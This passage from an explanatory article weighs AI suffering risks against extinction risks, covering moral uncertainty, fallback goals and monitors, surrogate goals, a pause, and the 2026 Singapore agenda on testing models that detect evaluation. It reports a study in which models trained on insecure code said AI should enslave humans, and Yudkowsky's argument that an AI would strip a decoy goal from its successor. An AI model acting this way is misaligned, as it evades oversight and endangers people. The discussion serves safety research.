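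Wild animals on Earth are a less speculative case, since humanity might eventually learn to relieve their suffering. DiGiovanni answers that people might also take wildlife to other planets. Even a one-in-a-million chance that they would fill a million planets adds, on average, one Earth's worth of wildlife, which could cancel out everything they achieved here.

Efforts to prevent extinction, such as measures against nuclear war or pandemics, can also prevent disasters that would leave survivors in a poorer and more hostile world, which might develop dangerous technology with little care. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that preventing such disasters has half as much long-term impact as preventing extinction. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future*, argues that this benefit could make preventing extinction worthwhile even if the future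 would be worse than extinction. DiGiovanni sees some merit in this argument but thinks people who mainly want greater cooperation or fewer disasters should pursue those goals directly.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also tested their conclusion against the moral view least favorable to it that they could construct, one strongly focused on preventing bad things, unlikely to change on reflection, and unlike most people's values. On that view, they judged most work specifically against extinction to be "somewhat unexciting or neutral", but thought work to prevent extinction by misaligned AI was probably still positive. DiGiovanni argues that preventing extinction isn't reliably good and that reducing suffering risks is a better use of effort, but he doesn't propose making extinction more likely.

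Many such arguments assume that the long-term future is good on average. Kruus questions this assumption in *Axiological Cluelessness* and thinks we appear to face "significant or complete ignorance" in this area. The dispute about wildlife and rescues gives his view some support, because small changes to guesses about distant events reversed the answer. It gives less support to the claim that we are totally ignorant about AI, because people can at least study the systems that might cause an extinction.

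### Deciding without knowing which moral view is right

A person who can't choose between moral theories could average them. Suppose you think there is an 80 per cent chance that *v* is −1 and a 20 per cent chance that it is −50. The weighted average is −10.8, low enough to make preventing extinction harmful in the example, even though you think −50 is probably wrong. DiGiovanni notes that suffering matters at least as much as happiness on every reasonable theory, and more on some. Averaging therefore tends to give suffering extra weight.

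The value of the good future is uncertain too. Suppose you also think there is a 20 per cent chance that the good future in the example is as good as any future could be, worth 1 instead of 0.1. Its average value is then 0.28, and the break-even falls to about −22, so preventing extinction would be worthwhile again at −10.8. Averaging over views about suffering but not over views about happiness will give a misleading answer.

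An average also requires a common scale for theories that disagree about what matters. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers five ways to build one, but philosophers don't agree on which is right, or even on whether such comparisons make sense. The problem is worst for views on which nothing can outweigh torture. If we take those views literally, even slight belief in them would override every other moral view, and most people would refuse to base all their decisions on a theory they think is almost certainly false.

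Under the simplest alternative, acting on whichever theory seems most plausible, someone who was 51 per cent confident in classical utilitarianism would ignore every other theory, even if one of them implied that the result would be an enormous moral disaster. Sotala and Gloor would rather look for measures that people with different values can all support, which makes it less urgent to decide who is right.

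### The value of keeping options open

Uncertainty about ethics can also be a reason to let wiser people decide later. Bostrom argues that we may not yet know what a very good future would be, so we should preserve humanity's ability to find out and act on the answer. If people survive, they can still decide against settling space if they discover it would be terrible, whereas extinction can't be reversed.

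Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept this argument but think it adds only a little value. Calling off the settlement of space for moral reasons would take more than small improvements on the present. Future people would have to understand what settlement would be like, care enough to give up the gains, and be organized well enough to stop every group that wanted to go anyway.

People who met all those conditions would probably settle space in a fairly humane way, so they would have less need to stop. The worst futures are more likely to come from a misaligned AI, a cruel ruler or a society that doesn't care about its victims, none of which would want to stop. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, a section of Rozendal's thesis, makes the same case. If a terrible future is locked in, anyone who still wants to end it lacks the power.

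If people in the example notice and stop the suffering in one out of ten suffering futures, leaving a future worth 0, the break-even falls only from −7.9 to about −8.8. If they stop it in nine out of ten, the break-even falls to −79. Survival therefore adds little option value unless future people are willing and able to correct a terrible mistake. Bostrom's own description of the state we should aim for includes better judgment, greater ability to coordinate, and values uncorrupted by technological progress. A lock-in that destroyed those abilities would end humanity's options even if billions of people were still alive.

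## Which measures lower both risks, and which trade one for the other?

Sotala and Gloor hope that people with different values can agree on measures that lower both risks, or lower one without raising the other. The table sorts the main proposals by their likely effects on each risk, using existential risk in its broad sense.

| Measure | Existential risk | Suffering risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable alignment | Lower | Lower if the AI's users care about its possible victims |
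| Less racing between developers | Lower | Lower |
| Limits on concentrated power | Lower | Lower, though rival powers may threaten one another |
| Slower, better supervised development | Lower | Lower if people use the time well |
| Fallback goals | Slightly lower | Lower |
| Separation in design | Little change | Lower |
| Surrogate goals | Lower if a conflict could kill everyone | Lower |
| Protections for possibly sentient AI | Little change, unless they prevent shutdown | Lower |
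| Wider moral concern | Little change | Probably lower |
| Disaster shelters | Lower | Slightly higher |
| Partial alignment | Lower | Possibly higher |
| Strong central control | Less extinction, more risk of permanent tyranny | Depends on who is in control |
| Delaying space settlement | Slightly higher | Lower |

### Making AI development safer

Alignment would probably lower both risks, because an AI that reliably did what people wanted would be unlikely to kill them or to create a future full of agony, which few people want. Sotala and Gloor add that an aligned superintelligence could prevent anyone else from creating such a future. The main weakness of alignment is that it protects only the beings the AI's users care about, and a cruel ruler could also use an obedient AI.

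Alignment research may also speed up the technology it is meant to make safe. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that much of this well-intentioned work speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities, and that the fundamental danger is the power of superintelligence itself, whether or not it escapes human control. A model that follows instructions better is also a better product, and its sales help pay for the next model. The objection is weaker for research that only detects bad goals, because a test for hidden goals does little to make a model more capable.

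Less racing between developers would help because those in a hurry skip precautions that don't improve their products. DiGiovanni points out that precautions against improbable worst cases are usually of this kind. Companies that worked together could also make sure that their AIs had compatible ideas of a fair bargain, which would make conflict between the AIs less likely. But each developer would like the others to slow down first. Sotala and Gloor borrow a comparison from the writer Scott Alexander, who argues that nearly everyone would be better off if every country halved its military and spent the savings on infrastructure, but no country has an incentive to do it on its own.

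Limits on concentrated power make it harder for a small group to rule permanently or for a sadist to torment people on a vast scale. DiGiovanni suggests that AI companies improve their defenses against hackers and strengthen their internal checks and balances. For instance, a company could require people from several departments to approve any change to its most capable model's goals, so that no executive could secretly make the model loyal to them. Baumann (2017) would also try to keep people with psychopathic, narcissistic or sadistic traits out of powerful positions, though they may be good at hiding these traits. But dividing power also leaves more groups able to misuse AI or threaten one another.

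Slower development would give people more time for all of this. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that governments halt dangerous AI advances until development can proceed without catastrophic risks, while people keep access to current, safe applications. The computer scientist Mark Miller opposes a pause. According to a summary of his debate with Yudkowsky that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, Miller thinks a pause would make it more likely that a single superintelligence dominates the world, which he considers the greatest danger. This could happen if law-abiding developers stopped while a secret project continued without rivals, so a pause depends on inspectors finding such projects. A pause would also do little to reduce suffering risks if people remained as indifferent to digital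 minds as before.

### Where policy stood in 2026

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, July 2026) sets out a technical research agenda that drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, who took part in a personal capacity. The agenda leaves out policy research and is not binding, but it shows what experts in rival companies and countries can agree on.

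Several of the agenda's priorities concern loss of control. Researchers need tests that work even when a model can tell it is being tested, and ways to check the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI systems. Outside authorities need to know when companies are using very powerful systems internally. The agenda also supports hardware mechanisms that would let a company or country prove it was keeping a promise without revealing its secrets. Such proof would address one of the main obstacles to slowing an AI race.

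Casper and Mindermann think competitors can cooperate on safety where they give up little by doing so, as Boeing and Airbus do when they share safety information. This is a realistic place to start, but it doesn't remove the reasons to race. One is revenue from the most advanced models, which grew by more than 400 per cent in a year.

Existing rules mostly require developers to look for dangers. According to Casper and Mindermann, regulations such as the European Union's AI Act and the voluntary commitments of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google call for developers to identify and assess risks rigorously. The results can determine whether a company may release a system that cost billions of dollars. But Casper and Mindermann add that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and more accountability to use them.

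Better supervision is also difficult once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Anyone can then download the model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. The Singapore agenda estimates that models with public weights are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so a rule that covers only the leading companies would keep a dangerous ability under supervision for a year at most. For this reason, the 2026 edition has a separate section on society's resilience when prevention fails.

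The agenda turns its research priorities into seven areas of policy, from cyberattacks to loss of control, none of which concerns animals or the welfare of AI systems. In the same month, Leighton and Veldran asked policymakers and developers to assess how AI systems affect suffering, prioritize preventing it, keep AI under responsible human control and base international cooperation on compassionate values. Progress on preventing loss of control would also lower some suffering risks, but people who fully controlled AI could still make digital workers suffer.

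### Fallback goals and separation in design

Sotala and Gloor think it should be much easier to build an AI that avoids creating a terrible future than one that creates an excellent future, because an excellent future requires getting far more details right. One way to avoid a terrible future is to give the AI a fallback goal, a simpler and less ambitious aim that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety checks.

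Suppose an AI is assigned to settle other planets, and a separate monitor finds that its plans include creating millions of minds that nobody approved. The AI might then switch to a fallback goal of stopping all expansion and handing control back to people. But people with different values would have to agree on the monitor's checks, and the switch would have to happen at the right time. A bug could also disable the fallback along with the main goal. In 2019, a bug at OpenAI reversed both a model's goal and the penalty meant to restrain it.

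Giving an AI the fallback goal of reducing suffering could make matters worse. If there were several superintelligences, the others could create suffering to force the AI to do what they wanted. A passive goal, such as shutting down safely, would give them less to threaten.

Yudkowsky proposes keeping an AI's design far from any design that would produce something worse than death. An AI with a complete description of human values is only one reversed sign away from such a design, as in Tomasik's SignFlip example, and an extortionist could use the description to work out what to threaten. Yudkowsky doesn't think designers can keep the same distance from ordinary existential risk, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that could destroy it. Far fewer designs would lead to outcomes worse than extinction, so designers can try to stay well away from them.

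Yudkowsky explains why a decoy would fail to protect against an AI's goal being reversed. Designers would tell the AI that the worst possible event is for someone to write a particular meaningless string of characters on a piece of paper. If the goal were reversed, the AI would fill the universe with those pieces of paper, which would be no worse than filling it with paperclips. But the AI would notice that the only reason anyone might cause this event is that its own goal ranks it worst, so it would remove the decoy when it designed its successor.

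Yudkowsky's preferred solution is never to give an early AI a complete description of human values. The AI would do limited tasks and avoid large effects on the world unless its operators had approved them. People labeling its training examples would mark both death and fates worse than death simply as "bad". Reversing the AI's goal would then not point it toward torture in particular.

This protection has two drawbacks. An AI that can't distinguish death from torture has no reason to prefer death when one of the two is unavoidable, so its safety depends on its caution about large effects. It also can't design a utopia by itself, since it doesn't know what people value. Separately, the method may be hard to apply to language models, because the human writing they learn from includes detailed accounts of what people fear most. Designers would have to keep that knowledge from shaping the AI's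 goals, even if they couldn't prevent the AI from learning it.

### Turning threats toward something harmless

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that gives an extortionist something harmless to threaten. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the name a year later.

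In the earlier example, Red threatens to torment minds unless Blue hands over 20 of its 100 galaxies. Before bargaining begins, Blue could build an AI to negotiate on its behalf and give it an extra goal of preventing anyone from filling galaxies with blank metal cubes. Blue doesn't care about cubes, but its negotiator would give in to a threat to make them exactly as often as Blue would have given in to a threat of torment.

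Suppose Blue's side refuses half the time. Red loses two galaxies if it carries out the threat of torment and 1.9 if it makes the cubes. The table shows the average results, with Blue's judged by its original values.

| Red's threat | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Torment | 109 | 65 |
| Metal cubes | 109.05 | 90 |

Red does slightly better by threatening cubes, and Blue does much better because it now loses nothing it originally cared about when it refuses. Red gets its 20 galaxies as often as before, but nobody is tormented.

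This is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, which DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* defines as a change in how parties bargain that makes all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. Red and Blue don't have to agree on what would be fair, which helps because even very intelligent negotiators might never agree on that.

The same approach could reduce the risk of extinction. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. One always demands a 50 per cent share, while the other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. The demands add up to 130 per cent, so the device goes off. Each AI could instead promise that if their demands clash, it will try to seize control without such a device, provided the other promises the same. They would still fight, but somebody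 might survive. They could even agree to accept the outcome of a simulated war, which would be safer still if the simulation contained no sentient beings.

The main weakness is that protection gives Blue a reason to make its negotiator tougher, since refusing no longer harms Blue. Red may expect this and go back to threatening torment, so Blue has to prove that its negotiator still gives in as often as before. DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. Two parties might also insist on different improvements and get stuck in a new dispute.

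Early decisions could accidentally rule out surrogate goals. Suppose developers sensibly forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no human is available. That would solve the problem, but a misaligned AI might abuse any such exception. Surrogate goals also don't protect against a sadist who wants to cause suffering for its own sake, or against suffering that is a by-product.

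### Keeping malice out of training

Developers can also try to prevent AI systems from becoming malicious. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page describes how Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. In some models, up to half of the answers were misaligned.

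One remedy is "inoculation prompting", in which developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, and leave it out when people use the model. Because the instruction already asks for the trait, training puts less pressure on the model to change its general character. In a simple test, researchers trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, adding the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the examples. Without the instruction, the trained model used capitals but still answered in English.

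The method could lower both risks, since a malicious AI might kill people or torment them. But later work found that prompts similar to the one used in training could still bring out the unwanted trait. The researchers reduced this problem by training the model on clearly safe examples with other prompts.

### Protecting digital minds and widening moral concern

Protections for AI systems that might be sentient would address the most direct causes of digital suffering, but nobody yet knows which systems need them. Sotala and Gloor want more research on which biological structures and programs produce suffering. They also mention the philosopher David Pearce's idea of minds motivated by "gradients of bliss", which would feel better when they did well and less good when they made a mistake, but never bad. If this is possible, a company could motivate digital workers without making them suffer.

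Some protections for AI models could conflict with safety. Banning developers from testing a model or switching it off would make a dangerous AI harder to control. The law could instead allow both but require developers to keep an inactive copy of the model and avoid pointless cruelty, which would protect the model at much less risk to people.

Wider moral concern could help prevent suffering, whatever its cause. DiGiovanni argues that vast suffering can happen only if those who hold most of the power don't care enough to prevent it. Even a minority that cared about animals and digital minds could achieve a lot in a political system that encouraged compromise. Advocates could also challenge the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even if their suffering benefits no one.

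But concern for certain beings may lead people to create more of them. A civilization that learned to value animals might fill other planets with wildlife, much of which would live miserably. Advocates can reduce this danger by stressing that causing suffering is wrong, instead of saying only that more animals or digital minds would be good. DiGiovanni adds that a campaign for one set of values may provoke a campaign against it, and that a crude message could encourage drastic action based on poor predictions.

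### Disaster shelters

An underground shelter could let a few thousand people survive an engineered plague and rebuild civilization. If their descendants later created vast suffering, the shelter would have helped make it possible. The shelter trades a lower extinction risk for a higher suffering risk only if everyone would have died without it, the survivors' descendants regain advanced technology, and nothing equally bad would have replaced humanity.

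The increase in suffering risk would probably be small. If a shelter raises humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point, and one surviving future in 80 turns out terrible, as in the earlier trade-off example, the shelter adds a 1 in 8,000 chance of a terrible future. Its builders could reduce that chance by storing records of how advanced technology had gone wrong. Shelters would protect people much less against a misaligned AI, which could look for those inside.

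### Partial alignment

Incomplete alignment research could replace AIs that are indifferent to people with AIs whose goals are almost right. Suppose it lowers the risk of takeover by an indifferent AI by 10 percentage points, raising the chance of a good future by nine points and the chance of a near miss that creates vast suffering by one.

Indifferent AIs might also cause vast suffering as a by-product. If one in ten of them would do so, the research removes one point of suffering risk and adds one, so the total doesn't change. If the figure is one in a hundred, the research removes only 0.1 points, and suffering risk rises by 0.9 points. The research therefore trades extinction risk for suffering risk only if the share of the shifted probability that goes to disastrous near misses is larger than the share of indifferent AIs that would have caused vast suffering anyway.

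Nobody knows either share. Alignment researchers can make the trade less likely by combining their work with separation in design and checks for reversed goals. Stopping alignment research wouldn't solve the problem, because companies need models that follow instructions and would continue the work themselves.

### Strong central control

A world authority with enough power to stop every dangerous AI project would lower the risk of extinction, but it could also become a permanent tyranny. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which a safer but more authoritarian world is worth less overall. Central control would raise suffering risks as well only if the authority were cruel or indifferent to some of its possible victims and nobody could remove or correct it.

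A lack of central control also creates a suffering risk. Sotala and Gloor imagine that the makers of the first superintelligence tell it to give every living person a planet or galaxy, with no rules about what they may do there. Among billions of owners, some would almost certainly use theirs for torture. An authority that banned torture everywhere but had little other power could prevent this. Its power would be hard to limit, though, because inspectors with access to every computer could also use that access to find dissent.

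### Delaying space settlement

Delaying space settlement would give people time to decide how to treat animals and digital minds before distance made common rules almost impossible. It would also keep humanity on one planet for longer, but that raises extinction risk only if colonies could survive without Earth and would escape whatever destroyed it.

If colonies would reduce extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points per century, delaying them by 200 years adds about 0.2 points. In the earlier trade-off example, preventing one point of suffering risk was worth more than preventing eleven points of extinction risk, even if the suffering future was only as bad as the best future was good. On those numbers, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers suffering risk by about 0.02 points, or one chance in 5,000. That is a small reduction to expect from two centuries of preparation, but people would have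 to use the time to lower suffering risk.

Trying to impose a delay could be worse than either result. Baumann warns that attempts to stop technological progress lead to fights with people who want its benefits, and that the two sides' efforts cancel out. But he allows that slower progress could be part of a political compromise.

### Why people with different priorities should cooperate

Suppose Ada mainly wants to prevent extinction, Omar mainly wants to prevent suffering, and each can fund one project. Ada's favorite project lowers extinction risk by 10 units but raises suffering risk by 3. Omar's favorite lowers suffering risk by 4 but raises extinction risk by 8. Either could instead fund work to prevent AI arms races, which lowers extinction risk by 6 and suffering risk by 2 for each of them who funds it. The table shows the combined effects.

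| Ada pays for | Omar pays for | Extinction risk | Suffering risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her favorite | His favorite | −2 | −1 |
| Her favorite | Preventing races | −16 | +1 |
| Preventing races | His favorite | +2 | −6 |
| Preventing races | Preventing races | −12 | −4 |

If both choose their favorites, they mostly undo each other's work. If both pay to prevent races, Ada gets six times as much of what she wants and Omar gets four times as much. But each would do even better by breaking the agreement while the other kept it, so they need some way to trust each other, such as a contract, a jointly managed fund or the prospect of working together again. DiGiovanni adds that people who reason alike have another reason to cooperate, since each can expect the other to reach the same decision.

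A deal also has to reflect how much each side can contribute. Suppose Ada has ten times as much money as Omar. If both follow their own preferences, extinction risk falls by 92 and suffering risk rises by 26. Putting all their money into preventing races would lower extinction risk by only 66, so Ada would refuse. But if she moves a tenth of her money into preventing races and Omar moves all of his, extinction risk falls by 102 and suffering risk rises by 23, and both prefer this to no deal. Suffering risk, Omar's main concern, still rises, so a small group that wants to lower it needs allies as well as deals.

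### Who works on suffering risks

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a charity in London, has the most developed research program on suffering risks from AI. Its *Summer Update 2026* describes one research stream on malicious personalities in AI models and another on safe Pareto improvements. Six of the Center's eight summer fellows worked on AI personalities, one on safe Pareto improvements and one on broader strategy for suffering risks. The Center says "very limited capacity" is holding back its bargaining research, and it ran a four-week course in August to train more people.

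The Center for Reducing Suffering focuses on ethics, political institutions and introducing people to the subject. The EA Forum's *S-risk* page lists the center's call for applicants to an introductory fellowship in December 2025. Forethought works on some of the same topics as part of a broader program. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) sought $3.9 million for work on AI-enabled coups, digital rights, space governance and building the field.

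By comparison, the Center on Long-Term Risk asked for $400,000 to complete its 2026 budget in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* shows that a single fund for global catastrophic risks gave $1.67 million in 2025 to ten projects on nuclear weapons, biological threats and AI. These sums measure different things, but the numbers of people involved also suggest that suffering risks receive fewer resources. The Singapore agenda alone had more than 100 contributors, while 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 50 people specialize in suffering risks. Many of those contributors study problems far short of extinction, and some of their work would lower suffering risks too. They are less likely to work on surrogate goals and separation in design, because an AI company can sell a reliable product without either.
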